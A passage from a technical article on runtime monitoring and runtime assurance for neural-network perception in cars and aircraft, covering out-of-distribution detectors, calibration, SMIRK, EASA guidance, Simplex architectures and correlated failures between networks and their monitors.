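| The car is driving in conditions that the ODD allows | Position, speed, time of day, rain sensor | Each value is within its permitted range |
| The camera works properly | Time stamps, repeated frames, sharpness | Frames are new, punctual and sharp |
| The images resemble the training images | Brightness, contrast, reconstruction error | The values are common in the training data |
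| The network responds as it did to images it got right | Values in its inner layers | They are close to the values for correct outputs |
| The detection is reliable enough to act on | Calibrated confidence | It is above a set limit |
| The output makes physical sense | Position and size of each box, earlier frames, a map | Signs do not jump, vanish or hang in the sky |
| The car runs the network that the developers tested | Checksum of the weights, software versions | They match the release |
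| Each condition is about as common as in the tests | Logs from the whole fleet | The shares have not changed much |
| The safety requirements still fit | Accident reports, new road signs, changes in the law | People review the requirements |

A car cannot check some assumptions. For example, it cannot detect wrong labels in the test data, so the developers have to deal with those before release.

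Most of the signals in the table are also indirect, because the car has no complete and current list of the stop signs ahead to check the detector against. Paterson and colleagues want run-time monitoring to compare the component's performance with its requirements, but the performance requirement in their example is a mean average precision, which nobody can calculate without labelled images. A monitor therefore has to check for something that tends to accompany errors, such as an unfamiliar image, or use a second source that is also incomplete, such as a map.

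### Detection rate and false-alarm rate

Two numbers describe how well a monitor works. The detection rate is the share of wrong outputs for which it raises an alarm, and the false-alarm rate is the share of correct outputs for which it does so:

$$\text{DR} = P(\text{alarm} \mid \text{output wrong}), \qquad \text{FAR} = P(\text{alarm} \mid \text{output correct})$$

Most monitors calculate a score and compare it with a threshold. A stricter threshold raises both the detection rate and the false alarm rate, so neither is very informative without the other.

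When errors are rare, even a good monitor produces mostly false alarms. Suppose a network is wrong on one image in 1,000, and its monitor detects 90% of errors but also raises a false alarm on 1% of correct outputs. In 100,000 images, the monitor raises 90 alarms for the 100 errors and 999 for the 99,900 correct outputs, so only 8% of its alarms are genuine. Adding monitors makes this worse, because five independent monitors with the same false-alarm rate would raise at least one false alarm on 4.9% of correct outputs.

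Researchers often publish a different detection rate, the share of unusual inputs that a monitor flags. A monitor might flag 95% of foggy images while the network makes most of its errors in sunshine. A safety case needs the detection rate for wrong outputs, ideally for the dangerous ones.

### Operating conditions and sensor health

The simplest monitors compare measurements with the limits in the ODD. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. Its ODD requires the aircraft to be between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles from the runway, on a descent path of 2.2 to 3.8 degrees, and banked by no more than 10 degrees. Satellite navigation and motion sensors could supply these values. The monitor is a short list of rules, so engineers can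 verify it like other traditional software.

The same ODD also requires clear daylight, distinctive runway markings and an unobstructed view. The monitor in the experiment does not check these conditions, partly because the dataset has no weather information. According to EASA's *Concept Paper*, monitoring the limits of the domain can be fairly simple when the input is a few numbers, but much more complicated when it is an image. A monitor that checks the limits of the ODD also cannot detect a condition that nobody thought to put in the ODD, or an error that the network makes in perfect conditions.

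A camera can fail while the car is well within its ODD. Mud may cover the lens, or the lens may go out of focus. A camera that keeps sending the same frame is especially dangerous because the frame looks normal. A detector of unfamiliar images would accept it, and the network's output would be correct only for the time when the frame was taken. Comparing consecutive frames and their time stamps easily reveals this fault.

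### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

An out-of-distribution input is one that differs from the inputs the developers used for training and testing. Dario and colleagues look for such inputs by measuring four properties of each image: brightness, saturation, the variety of its pixel values, and the amount of edges. They fit a curve to the values of each property in the training images and raise an alarm if a new image's value for any property falls at the extreme end of its curve. The check does not require running the network. But it can miss a stop sign on the back of a lorry, which is moving and does not apply to the car, because the image can have normal brightness and edges.

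Other detectors measure **distance in feature space**. The later layers of a network turn an image into a shorter list of numbers, called features. Engineers record the features $z$ of many training images and calculate their average $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, which describes how the features vary together. The Mahalanobis distance of a new image is then

$$D = \sqrt{(z-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(z-\mu)}$$

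If the features vary independently, this means measuring each deviation in standard deviations. Suppose feature A averages 10 with a standard deviation of 2, and feature B averages 5 with a standard deviation of 0.5. An image with values 14 and 5 has a distance of 2, while one with values 10 and 7 has a distance of 4. The second is more unusual, although its raw difference from the average is half as large. Other versions measure the distance to the nearest training examples, or draw boxes around the feature values of correct detections and raise an alarm for anything outside them.

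This method's weakness is that it relies on features from the network it is meant to check. Training encourages a network to keep the information that helps with its task and discard the rest. A stop sign printed on an advertising board may produce almost the same features as a real one, so its distance in feature space is small and the monitor accepts it.

**Reconstruction error** comes from a separate network called an autoencoder. One half compresses the image $x$ into far fewer numbers, and the other half tries to rebuild it as $x'$. After training on normal images only, the autoencoder should rebuild familiar images well and unfamiliar ones badly. The monitor compares the average squared difference over all $m$ pixel values with a threshold:

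$$e(x) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\big(x_j - x'_j\big)^2$$

A small unfamiliar object hardly changes an autoencoder's reconstruction error when that error is averaged over the whole image. An object 20 pixels wide and 20 high covers 0.13% of a 640 by 480 pixel image, so ordinary variation in the background can easily hide its effect. An autoencoder may also accurately reconstruct an unfamiliar but very simple image, such as a plain white wall.

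### Confidence and consistency

A detector network usually attaches a confidence value to each box. The values are calibrated if they match how often the network is right:

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{confidence} = c) = c$$

Networks often assign too much confidence to wrong outputs, so developers correct the confidence values using images kept out of training. They can also estimate uncertainty by measuring how much the outputs differ between several trained networks, or between runs of one network with some of its units switched off at random. Conformal prediction enlarges the output, for example by drawing a bigger box, just enough to include the right answer for a chosen share of calibration images.

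EASA distinguishes between epistemic and aleatory uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge, for instance when the training data do not cover the whole ODD, and developers can reduce it by adding suitable data. Aleatory uncertainty comes from randomness in the data, such as sensor noise, and some of it always remains. Disagreement between networks mainly reflects epistemic uncertainty, but networks trained on the same data may also agree on the same mistake.

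Calibration is a property of averages. Suppose a detector reports 95% confidence for 1,000 detections, 900 in clear weather and 100 in fog. If 99% of the detections in clear weather and 59% of those in fog are right, then 950 of the 1,000 are right and the detector is perfectly calibrated overall, but its confidence in fog is far too high. Even a detector that is calibrated in every condition makes some confident errors. Of 1,000 detections with 99.9% confidence, about one will be wrong, and the confidence values do not show which. And if the detector misses a stop sign completely, it produces no box and therefore no confidence value to check.

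Plausibility and consistency checks use knowledge about the world. As a car goes from 80 metres to 40 metres away from a stop sign, the sign's bounding box should double in width. If the sign vanishes for a frame and then returns, something is probably wrong. In the Uber accident in Tempe, the software kept changing its classification of the pedestrian in the seconds before the collision, which a consistency check could have flagged. Dario and colleagues note that these checks tend to be specific to one application and need expert knowledge. They are also weakest against persistent errors. A stop sign pictured on an advertising board grows as smoothly as a real one, and a sign that the network misses in every frame causes no inconsistency. An up-to-date map could reveal the missing sign.

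### A unified framework and its runway experiment

Researchers in different fields developed these monitors, and often used the same words for different things. Dario and colleagues sort them by the risk they address:

- **ODD monitors** detect conditions in which the system is not meant to work.
- **Out-of-distribution monitors** detect inputs that the ODD allows but that differ from the training data. They examine only the inputs.
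- **Out-of-model-scope monitors** use the network's internal values or outputs to detect probable errors, whatever the cause.

Under this scheme, a detector that uses the network's own features is an out-of-model-scope monitor, although most papers call it an out-of-distribution detector. An unusual feature value may come from an unusual image or from the network processing an ordinary image incorrectly, and the monitor cannot tell which. Dario and colleagues therefore want to judge such monitors by how well they predict errors.

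One monitor of each type was tested on runway detection. The test used a small YOLO network trained on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways, made with Google Earth Studio, and tested on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 other runways. The ODD monitor checks the aircraft's position and attitude, and the out-of-distribution monitor checks the four image properties. The out-of-model-scope monitor draws boxes around the values in the network's last layer before its output. The whole image counted as wrong if the network missed the runway or reported a false one. A predicted runway box needed an IoU of at least 0.7 with the true box to be correct.

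Without monitors, the network was wrong on 20.2% of the images. Dario and colleagues give their results as shares of all images, from which one can calculate the following rates:

| Monitor | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Images rejected | Errors among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0% | 20.2% |
| ODD | 23% | 20% | 20.5% | 19.6% |
| Out-of-distribution | 20% | 19% | 19.1% | 19.9% |
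| Out-of-model-scope | 20% | 8% | 10.6% | 18.1% |
| All three | 48% | 39% | 40.8% | 17.7% |

Together, the monitors caught almost half the errors, but they rejected 41% of all images. Rejecting the same number of images at random would have caught 41% of the errors. The ODD and out-of-distribution monitors hardly did better than chance, while the out-of-model-scope monitor caught about twice as many errors as random rejection would have. Dario and colleagues found that the gains from the individual monitors nearly add up when the monitors are combined, and take this as evidence that they complement each other. This evidence is weak, because monitors that rejected images at random would also catch mostly different errors.

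The comparison is somewhat unfair to the ODD monitor, because rejecting an image is right whenever the aircraft is outside the permitted approach path. The safety case does not cover the network's output there, even if the output happens to be correct. The network is also far too inaccurate for real landings, and a more accurate one might give different rates. Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors reject too many good images to be used in safety-critical systems.

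In a second experiment, they damaged the test images in five ways at three levels of severity, without changing the recorded position of the aircraft. The ODD monitor could not detect this, so they tested only the other two. Three of the 15 cases show how much the results varied:

| Damage | Network wrong | Errors caught by out-of-distribution monitor | Images it rejected | Errors caught by out-of-model-scope monitor |
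|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong noise | 82% | 100% | 100% | 6% |
| Strong fog | 29% | 96% | 95% | 27% |
| Medium frosted blur | 39% | 16% | 19% | 16% |

The out-of-distribution monitor caught nearly all the errors in fog by rejecting nearly every image, even though the network was right on 71% of them. Frosted blur kept the four image properties close to normal, so the monitor missed most of the errors. The out-of-model-scope monitor did worst on noisy images, where the network also did worst, presumably because the noise disturbed the values the monitor uses. Dario and colleagues therefore recommend filtering out clearly abnormal images before they reach the network and using the out-of-model-scope monitor on the rest.

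Used together, the three monitors still accepted wrong outputs for 10.5% of undamaged images. Many of these are what Dario and colleagues call in-distribution errors, failures on inputs similar to the training data. They write that the reasons for such errors can rarely be understood, although adversarial attacks are one known source. An example might be a stop sign in good light with a branch across one corner, which a car's network confidently labels as something else. Because the image is ordinary, the confidence is high and the camera is working, a monitor that relies on these signals will accept the output. The car therefore needs independent information, such as a map or a sensor of another kind.

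### SMIRK, an emergency brake with an autoencoder

A monitor can also reduce one hazard and increase another. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a complete safety case for the neural network component of SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency-braking system that runs in a driving simulator. The safety case follows AMLAS and covers a very small ODD: a rural road in clear daylight, a top speed of 70 kilometres per hour, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian.

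When SMIRK's radar detects an object that the car would reach in less than four seconds, a YOLO network searches the latest camera image for pedestrians. If it detects one, an autoencoder checks whether that part of the image resembles the training data. Hand-coded rules then reject impossible results, such as a pedestrian in the air. The car brakes only if the detection passes every check.

The autoencoder is meant to prevent "ghost braking", in which the car brakes hard for something that is not a pedestrian. Borg and colleagues rate the severity as high because ghost braking can be fatal, and note that the driver could not counteract it. They simulated it with simple shapes, using cylinders in the training data and spheres, cones, cubes and pyramids in the tests.

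At first, the team gave the autoencoder the whole image. This looked promising for detecting nightfall or heavy fog, but a cone on the road changed the reconstruction error too little. They then gave it only the contents of the network's box, stretched to the proportions of an average pedestrian, and rejected anything with an error above 0.004. They switched this check off for distances below 10 metres because the errors for cylinders and pedestrians overlapped too much.

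These are the results on the verification data, which a separate team tested:

| | Limit | Network alone | With autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| False detections per image, within 80 m | 0.1% | 0.21% (330) | 0.015% (23) |
| Missed pedestrians, within 50 m | 7% | 0.18% (165) | 3.2% (2,927) |
| Five-frame sequences with two or more misses, within 80 m | 1% or 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The network alone exceeds the limit on false detections. With the autoencoder, which rejected every cube and pyramid, SMIRK stays well within the limit, but the number of missed pedestrians within 50 metres rose almost eighteenfold. SMIRK uses the autoencoder only after the network has reported a pedestrian, so the autoencoder can cancel a correct detection but cannot find a pedestrian the network missed. SMIRK also continues to reject an object once the autoencoder has rejected it, so a single wrong rejection can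 have a lasting effect.

Borg and colleagues conclude that SMIRK meets all its requirements. But their written requirement allows two or more misses in only 1% of sequences, while their results use a limit of 3%. With the autoencoder, SMIRK meets only the 3% limit.

The average for missed pedestrians also combines very different results for different people. The verification data contain three figures: a businesswoman, a child and a male construction worker. The construction worker accounts for 2,546 of the 2,762 additional misses, all of which occurred within 50 metres. Since each figure appears in about the same number of images, SMIRK missed the worker in roughly 9% of the images at this distance, which is more than the 7% limit. Borg and colleagues describe children as the most troublesome group, which is true of the network on its own.

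The development data had only three other figures, all in casual or business clothes, so the worker's clothing was probably unfamiliar to the autoencoder. The autoencoder is meant to reject unfamiliar objects, but this one was a person. In simulated drives, SMIRK still braked in all 25 scenarios with a pedestrian, including those with the construction worker, and avoided a collision in 23. The simulator shows little variation apart from moving clouds, and Borg and colleagues acknowledge that this particularly limits the value of the non-pedestrian examples. Those examples used only five simple shapes, while real roads contain far more kinds of objects.

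### Slow drift across a fleet

Monitors that check one image at a time cannot detect a change in how common each kind of image is. The detector in the earlier example fails far more often in fog. If the share of driving in fog rises from 5% to 30%, its overall failure rate more than triples, even though each foggy image is of a familiar kind.

To notice this, the manufacturer has to compare distributions. One common measure is the population stability index. If condition $i$ made up a share $p_i$ of the development data and makes up a share $q_i$ of recent driving, the index is

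$$\text{PSI} = \sum_i (q_i - p_i)\,\ln\frac{q_i}{p_i}$$

It is zero if nothing has changed, and about 0.52 for the change in fog. Engineers have to decide beforehand what value will trigger an investigation.

*Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) reviews 44 studies of how organisations monitor and govern machine learning systems in use. Different measures of drift are sensitive to different kinds of change. Some give early warning, while others accumulate evidence of a lasting decline more steadily. Augur, one of the reviewed methods, introduces artificial drift during development and compares each measure with the resulting loss of performance, so that developers can choose a suitable measure before release.

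A drift alarm often does not show what caused the change, which may be the season or a fault in the software that prepares the data. People may start to ignore alarms that nobody can explain. Another reviewed method uses a causal map of the system and its environment to trace a change to its likely source. Nirujan and colleagues found many prototypes and controlled experiments but few demonstrations of long-term use in production. The studies they reviewed also come from many fields, including healthcare, education and cybersecurity, so the results may not apply directly to a fleet of cars.

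If the manufacturer can find the missed signs afterwards, for instance with a map, it can also track errors directly. Suppose each car passes ten stop signs a day and misses 0.2% of them. If the miss rate doubles, a single car will miss about 15 signs a year instead of seven, which might be chance. In a fleet of 1,000 cars, misses rise from 20 a day to 40, and the manufacturer could notice within days. But if the rate doubles only in 50 cars with a faulty batch of cameras, the fleet's total rises from 20 to just 21. The manufacturer therefore has to compare groups of cars by camera, software version and region, as well as track the whole fleet.

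### What EASA and AMLAS recommend

EASA and the Swiss company Daedalean examined monitoring in a joint project on neural networks that detect other aircraft in camera images. Their report, *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), describes inputs that fit the distribution identified during development as "an essential prerequisite" for guaranteeing performance on new data. A failure rate measured in tests applies only to the mix of inputs in those tests, so checking the inputs during use helps keep that rate valid, including the part that comes from errors on ordinary inputs.

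EASA's guidance turns this into objectives for companies that seek approval. They should design the system so that it can

- indicate how confident it is in its output,
- monitor whether its inputs stay within the ODD, in both range and distribution,
- monitor whether its outputs stay within the specified limits on performance and confidence, and
- record the results of this monitoring.

EASA expects systems to detect inputs outside the ODD and to have functions that keep the operation safe when such inputs occur. Companies should define metrics, target values, thresholds and evaluation periods to show whether the design assumptions still hold in service. They should also collect data on accidents, near misses and gradual losses of safety margin. Recordings should be detailed enough to reconstruct the sequence of inputs and outputs during a deviation and, as far as possible, before it.

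These objectives specify what to monitor but set no required detection or false-alarm rate. The three monitors in the runway experiment resemble what EASA asks for, yet they missed half the errors. The applicant still has to show that its monitors are good enough for its particular system, and EASA expects experience in service to lead to better techniques.

AMLAS divides monitoring into two activities. Online monitoring checks the component at run time, so that the system can switch to another component or mode if necessary. In offline monitoring, people review whether the safety requirements themselves still fit as the surroundings and the organisation change. A town might introduce a new kind of temporary stop sign, or the manufacturer might start selling the car to delivery companies whose drivers stop and turn far more often.

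Paterson and colleagues describe an AI system that hospitals used to support the diagnosis of prostate cancer. During deployment, people found hazards that the original analysis had missed. In one, the system correctly classified a tissue sample as cancerous but marked too little of the affected tissue on its map. A monitor that checked only the classification would have missed this error. The developers had to go back to the hazard analysis in stage 1.

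## What happens after an alarm, and how much can the safety argument claim for it?

An alarm prevents an accident only if the system then does something safer than following the network's output. In runtime assurance, engineers pair the high-performing but unproven network with a simpler function that they can verify. A monitor lets the network's commands through while they are safe and otherwise switches to the simpler function, called the fallback. *Comparing Run Time Assurance Approaches for Safe Spacecraft Docking* (2021) describes isolating unverified components as a benefit of this design.

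The unproven part can also be a person. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, describe a flight in May 2016 on which a student pilot in an F-16 fighter lost consciousness during a turn at almost nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Its Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) then rolled the wings level, pulled up and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Auto GCAS works the same way whatever the reason for the dive, and a monitor for a neural network likewise need not depend on how the network works.

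### The Simplex architecture

The classic design for runtime assurance is the Simplex architecture, which has a main controller, a fallback controller, a monitor and a switch. Suppose a neural network controls the speed of a car approaching a stationary obstacle, and the fallback is a short program that brakes at 5 metres per second squared.

Engineers start by defining the safe region. A car travelling at 20 metres per second, 30 metres from the obstacle, has not hit anything yet, but it needs 40 metres to stop. The safe region therefore contains only states from which the fallback can still prevent the collision. For a distance $d$ in metres and a speed $v$ in metres per second, this means

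$$d \ge \frac{v^2}{10}$$

The region depends on the fallback as well as the obstacle. If a wet road halves the braking force, the car needs 80 metres.

Under the switching condition, the fallback takes over if the network's command would take the car out of the safe region. The monitor checks this by calculating the state that would follow from each command before it takes effect. Suppose the monitor runs ten times a second and the network's command is to accelerate at 2 metres per second squared. A tenth of a second later, the car would be 2 metres closer to the obstacle and travelling at 20.2 metres per second, so it would need 40.8 metres to stop. The monitor therefore rejects the command if the obstacle is less than 42.8 metres away. A car that starts in the safe region stays there if the calculation is accurate, because every accepted command leads to a safe state and braking from a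 safe state leads to another.

For complicated systems, engineers may not be able to work out the whole region in advance. The monitor can instead simulate the fallback's manoeuvre from the predicted state and check that it ends in a safe state. This might be a standstill away from traffic for a car, or flying in a circle for an aeroplane. Auto GCAS predicts the path of its pull-up manoeuvre and compares it with a digital map of the terrain.

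Recovery also takes time. If half a second passes between the decision to brake and full braking, a car moving at 20 metres per second travels another 10 metres, so it needs 50 metres instead of 40. Waiting for five camera frames to confirm an alarm adds another 3.3 metres. Engineers can enlarge the margin to allow for these delays, but then the fallback intervenes unnecessarily more often. To find an acceptable margin for Auto GCAS, researchers had pilots fly towards the ground and start a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable. The developers concluded from the results that the system would not be a nuisance if it acted less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment.

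Finally, the design needs a condition for returning control to the network. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish between unlatched designs, which return control as soon as the switching condition no longer holds, and latched designs, which wait for a separate release condition. With an unlatched design, a car may alternate rapidly between braking and accelerating if the network keeps issuing the same unsafe command. With a latched design, it might wait until it has stopped or until a person has examined the problem. Auto GCAS keeps control until the aircraft is on a collision-free course. If the alarm came from doubtful perception, slowing down does not fix the cause, such as a dirty lens, so the release condition should also include evidence that the network is working properly again.

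### Filters that correct commands

A fallback that always brakes fully is safe in this example but uncomfortable. Instead of replacing an unsafe command, a filter can change it by the smallest amount that makes it safe. Let $u_{\text{net}}$ be the acceleration that the network commands, and let $h = 10d - v^2$ measure how far the car is inside the safe region, with $h = 0$ at the edge. The filter computes

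$$u = \arg\min_{u'} \,(u' - u_{\text{net}})^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \frac{dh}{dt} \ge -k\,h$$

The constraint allows $h$ to shrink, but more and more slowly as the car approaches the edge. For this car, it works out as $u \le kh/(2v) - 5$. With $k = 1$ per second, a speed of 20 metres per second and a command to accelerate at 2 metres per second squared, the two designs give these accelerations if the brakes act immediately:

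| Distance to obstacle | Simplex switch | Filter |
|---|---|---|
| 80 m | +2 | +2 |
| 60 m | +2 | 0 |
| 50 m | +2 | −2.5 |
| 40 m | −5 | −5 |

The filter intervenes earlier and more gently, but it needs more computation. Engineers also have to find a function $h$ for which a safe command always exists, which can be very hard for a complicated system. Both designs depend on an accurate model of the vehicle. If the road is more slippery than the model assumes, the guarantee no longer holds unless engineers included that uncertainty in the calculation.

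The standards body ASTM International published a practice for runtime assurance, F3269, in 2017. According to Hobbs and colleagues, it was the first ASTM standard for using the technique in unmanned aircraft, and the 2021 edition allowed filters as well as Simplex designs. The practice permits several fallbacks, which can conflict. If an aircraft is about to hit the ground and enter a no-fly zone, a system that deals with the most critical danger first may avoid the ground by flying into the zone.

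### How the safety argument changes

Adelard's safety case templates, by Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), include one for a sensor that contains a neural network and has a monitor. The top claim is that the combination has a required safety property. These claims support it:

- **Sensor:** The sensor has the properties that the argument assigns to it.
- **Guards:** The checks that make up the monitor detect when the system may leave its permitted operating region.
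- **Recovery:** An effective action then brings the system back into that region.

A "side claim" must justify the step from these claims to the top one. Bloomfield and colleagues consider the reasoning in the side claim more important than the structure, which they find unremarkable. The side claim has to show, for example, that a single broken camera cannot cause errors in both the sensor and its guards.

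This argument makes the safety claim depend less on the network. Suppose the network and monitor together may produce wrong outputs without an alarm at most 0.1% of the time. Without a monitor, the network has to meet this limit by itself. If the monitor catches 90% of errors, the network may be wrong up to 1% of the time. The monitor's 90% detection rate and the fallback's ability to act in time then become safety requirements that need their own evidence.

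Bloomfield and colleagues require more confidence in the guards than in the sensor, so they keep machine learning out of the guards and implement the recovery actions in conventional software. Machine-checked proofs of such software have become much easier to produce, as Anthropic reported in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026), which favours simple, conventional monitors. A proof can show that a guard rejects every image below a certain brightness, but only tests can show that dark images account for 90% of the network's errors.

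The template also lists defeaters, including that a guard may finish its check too late and that guards that intervene too readily may make the wider system less safe. The second concern also influenced Auto GCAS, whose developers ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions. One pilot said that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch the system off and lose its protection.

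### How many errors remain

Suppose a network is wrong 1% of the time. Its monitor catches 90% of the errors and raises a false alarm on 2% of correct outputs. In 100,000 outputs, the results are:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network wrong | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Network right | 1,980 | 97,020 | 99,000 |
| Total | 2,880 | 97,120 | 100,000 |

Undetected errors make up 0.1% of all outputs, a tenfold improvement. However, 2.88% of outputs raise an alarm, and only about 31% of these alarms are correct. At 30 frames per second, the car would get almost one alarm per second, so it could not make an emergency stop for each. It could respond to a single alarm by using another sensor or slowing down slightly, and stop only if the alarms continued.

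The 0.1% also leaves out failures of the fallback. Let $p$ be the network's error rate, $D$ the monitor's detection rate, $F$ its false-alarm rate and $b$ the probability that the fallback fails when it takes over. If the fallback fails equally often after real and false alarms, the overall failure rate is

$$p(1-D) + \big[pD + (1-p)F\big]\,b$$

If the fallback fails 1% of the time, the overall failure rate is 0.13%. If it fails 10% of the time, the overall rate is 0.39%, and false alarms contribute more than half of that because each one replaces a correct output with a less reliable response. If it fails about 31% of the time, which is also the share of alarms that are real, the system fails as often as the network would alone. In general, under these assumptions, the monitor reduces the failure rate only if the fallback's failure rate $b$ is lower than that share.

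The calculation treats every failure as equally serious. An unnecessary stop on an empty road is less serious than a missed pedestrian, so analysts should weight the terms by their consequences. A better network still helps, because if the network were wrong 20% of the time, the same monitor would leave 2% of outputs wrong and undetected. Hobbs and colleagues therefore describe runtime assurance as a way to increase confidence, not as a substitute for some confidence in the main controller.

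### When the network and monitor fail together

The monitor's 90% detection rate must apply to the errors that the network really makes. Developers may have measured it by inserting artificial errors, or they may have tested the monitor separately and assumed that its failures have nothing to do with the network's. But low sun, for example, could make a network miss a pedestrian and also blind the camera that the monitor uses. If the monitor misses every error of this kind and catches 90% of the others, the benefit shrinks quickly:

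| Share of network errors to which the monitor is blind | Undetected errors | Improvement | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.10% | 10 times | 31% |
| 10% | 0.19% | 5.3 times | 29% |
| 20% | 0.28% | 3.6 times | 27% |
| 50% | 0.55% | 1.8 times | 19% |
| 100% | 1.00% | none | 0% |

Two sensors can share some failures without always failing together. Bloomfield and colleagues give an example of two cameras that each miss 15% of vehicles, and calculate a 2% chance that both miss the same vehicle. This multiplication ($0.15^2 = 0.0225$) is valid only if the failures are independent, and the template requires evidence that they are. Suppose instead that one vehicle in ten is in glare, and that each camera independently misses 60% of those vehicles and 10% of the rest. Each camera still misses 15% overall, but both miss the same vehicle 4.5% of the time, twice the 2.25% calculated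 above.

Experiments with conventional software suggest that such overlap is normal. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and Popov, 2020) discusses a NASA-funded experiment and a programming competition with thousands of entrants. On average, adding a second, independently written program reduced the probability of failure by a factor of ten to a hundred. If two programs each failed once in 10,000 uses and their failures were independent, the factor would be 10,000. One explanation is that different programmers make similar mistakes because some parts of a problem are hard for everyone. Developers can use different sensors, training data and teams to reduce the overlap, but they still have to measure how much remains.

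Retraining can also create new shared failures. In an experiment that Bloomfield, Fletcher and Popov describe, a network classified computer network sessions as harmless or malicious. Additional training raised its accuracy from 97.7% to 99%, but of the 170,603 test cases, it now got 784 wrong that it had previously got right. After retraining, a car's camera network might likewise stop detecting objects that the car's LiDAR, a laser scanner that measures distances, also misses. The project did not study whether this happens in practice. Developers don't have to reverify an unchanged monitor after retraining the network, but they do have to remeasure how often the network and monitor fail together.

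### Why perception is harder to monitor

In the braking example, the monitor needs a measurement of the distance to the obstacle. If the network detects the obstacles, the monitor needs another way to detect them, and it may need perception as good as the network's. Auto GCAS avoids this problem because the ground, unlike pedestrians, does not move, so engineers can map it in advance.

Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge two limits of their template for perception. First, when a tiny change in an image flips the network's output, both outputs may still be within the permitted range. For example, "stop sign" and "no stop sign" are both plausible results, so a range check will not show which is wrong. Second, a single sensor and its monitor may not be able to reach the performance that an autonomous system needs.

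Bloomfield and colleagues also suggest maintaining a model of the surroundings, using it to predict what each sensor should detect, and investigating disagreements. If five independent sensors are each right 90% of the time, a majority is right 99.1% of the time. But if none of the sensors' training data includes a type of object, all five may miss it. The researchers therefore require evidence that the sensors fail independently, or at least a limit on how strongly their failures depend on each other.

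Another solution is to give the monitor an easier task. To prevent a collision, it only has to detect that something is in the way, without identifying it. Perception Simplex, an earlier design by some of the researchers behind Synergistic Simplex, uses LiDAR and a conventional geometric algorithm for this. The algorithm is certain to detect an obstacle of height $y$ at distance $x$ if

$$y \ge kx + b$$

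where $k$ and $b$ depend on the sensor and the algorithm's settings. Suppose $k = 0.01$ and $b = 0.2$ metres. The algorithm then detects any obstacle at least 0.7 metres high within 50 metres. If the car takes half a second to react and then brakes as before, it can stop within this distance from 20 metres per second. The guarantee would not apply at higher speeds or to a lower obstacle at the same distance. It also would not help with a missed stop sign, because a car can run a stop sign without any obstacle in its path.

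### Synergistic Simplex

Perception Simplex is also overcautious. Because it has no information about lanes, it may make an emergency stop for a parked car in the next lane. Traditional designs do not let the monitor use the network's outputs, since an error in them could then affect both. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) allows this under certain conditions.

In their design, the monitor receives lane boundaries from the machine learning system. It still brakes for an obstacle in the car's own lane, but only releases the accelerator for one in an adjacent lane and ignores obstacles further away. When the monitor rejects a command, it can also send the obstacle's position to the planner and request a new command. If the new command is unsafe too, the monitor applies the brakes.

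Engineers decide which outputs the monitor may use by drawing a graph of how information flows between the functions. The monitor may use a function's output only if no path connects that function, in either direction, with the function under supervision. Lane detection qualifies if it neither feeds obstacle detection nor depends on it. A function that prepares data for the obstacle detector does not qualify, because a single fault in it could both cause a missed obstacle and mislead the monitor. Bansal and colleagues also exclude functions that use the obstacle detector's results, because using them would create a loop that their analysis does not cover. They prove that under these conditions the car keeps Perception Simplex's protection against missed obstacles. For their vehicle, they also assume correct lane detection, stationary obstacles and working sensors.

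They tested the lane information in a driving simulator, with ten runs for each combination of design and obstacle position. To imitate a missed obstacle, they recorded the network's commands on an empty road and replayed them with an obstacle present:

| | Collisions, obstacle in own lane | Routes completed, obstacle in own lane | Routes completed, obstacle in next lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
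| Perception Simplex | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Synergistic Simplex | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

No car hit the obstacle in the next lane. The researchers tested communication from the monitor to the planner in a different simulator because the first driving network could not accept such information. In that simulator, the car completed 29 of 39 routes with an obstacle in its lane. The researchers have not yet tested communication in both directions together. Ten runs without a collision would by themselves support only a claim that the collision rate is below about 26%, so the safety claim depends on the proof and its assumptions.

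The most questionable assumption is that lane detection is correct. Bansal and colleagues compare it to the usual assumption that the brakes work, and point out that a car with faulty lane detection is unsafe anyway. They also write that relying on lane detection introduces no new kinds of failure. But if the lane boundaries are wrong, the monitor may place an obstacle in the next lane when it is straight ahead, and only release the accelerator where Perception Simplex would have braked.

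Their own formulas include this added risk. Suppose both lane and obstacle detection fail. Let $f_1$ be the probability that the lane fault leads directly to a dangerous action, $f_2$ the probability that the missed obstacle does so without a monitor, and $f_3$ the probability that the lane fault misleads the monitor. The probability of a dangerous action is then $f_1$ with Perception Simplex and

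$$f_1 + f_2 f_3\,(1-f_1)$$

with Synergistic Simplex. With invented values of 0.2, 0.9 and 0.5 for $f_1$, $f_2$ and $f_3$, these probabilities are 20% and 56%, compared with 92% for the network alone.

How much this matters depends on how often both functions fail at once. Their failures may not be statistically independent, even though the graph has no path between them. In the experiment, both functions were part of one driving network and used the same camera and LiDAR data, so glare or a fault in shared processing could affect both. None of the runs included faulty lane detection, so the experiment measured the gain in completed routes but not the added risk.

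## What more must be monitored if the network keeps learning in use?

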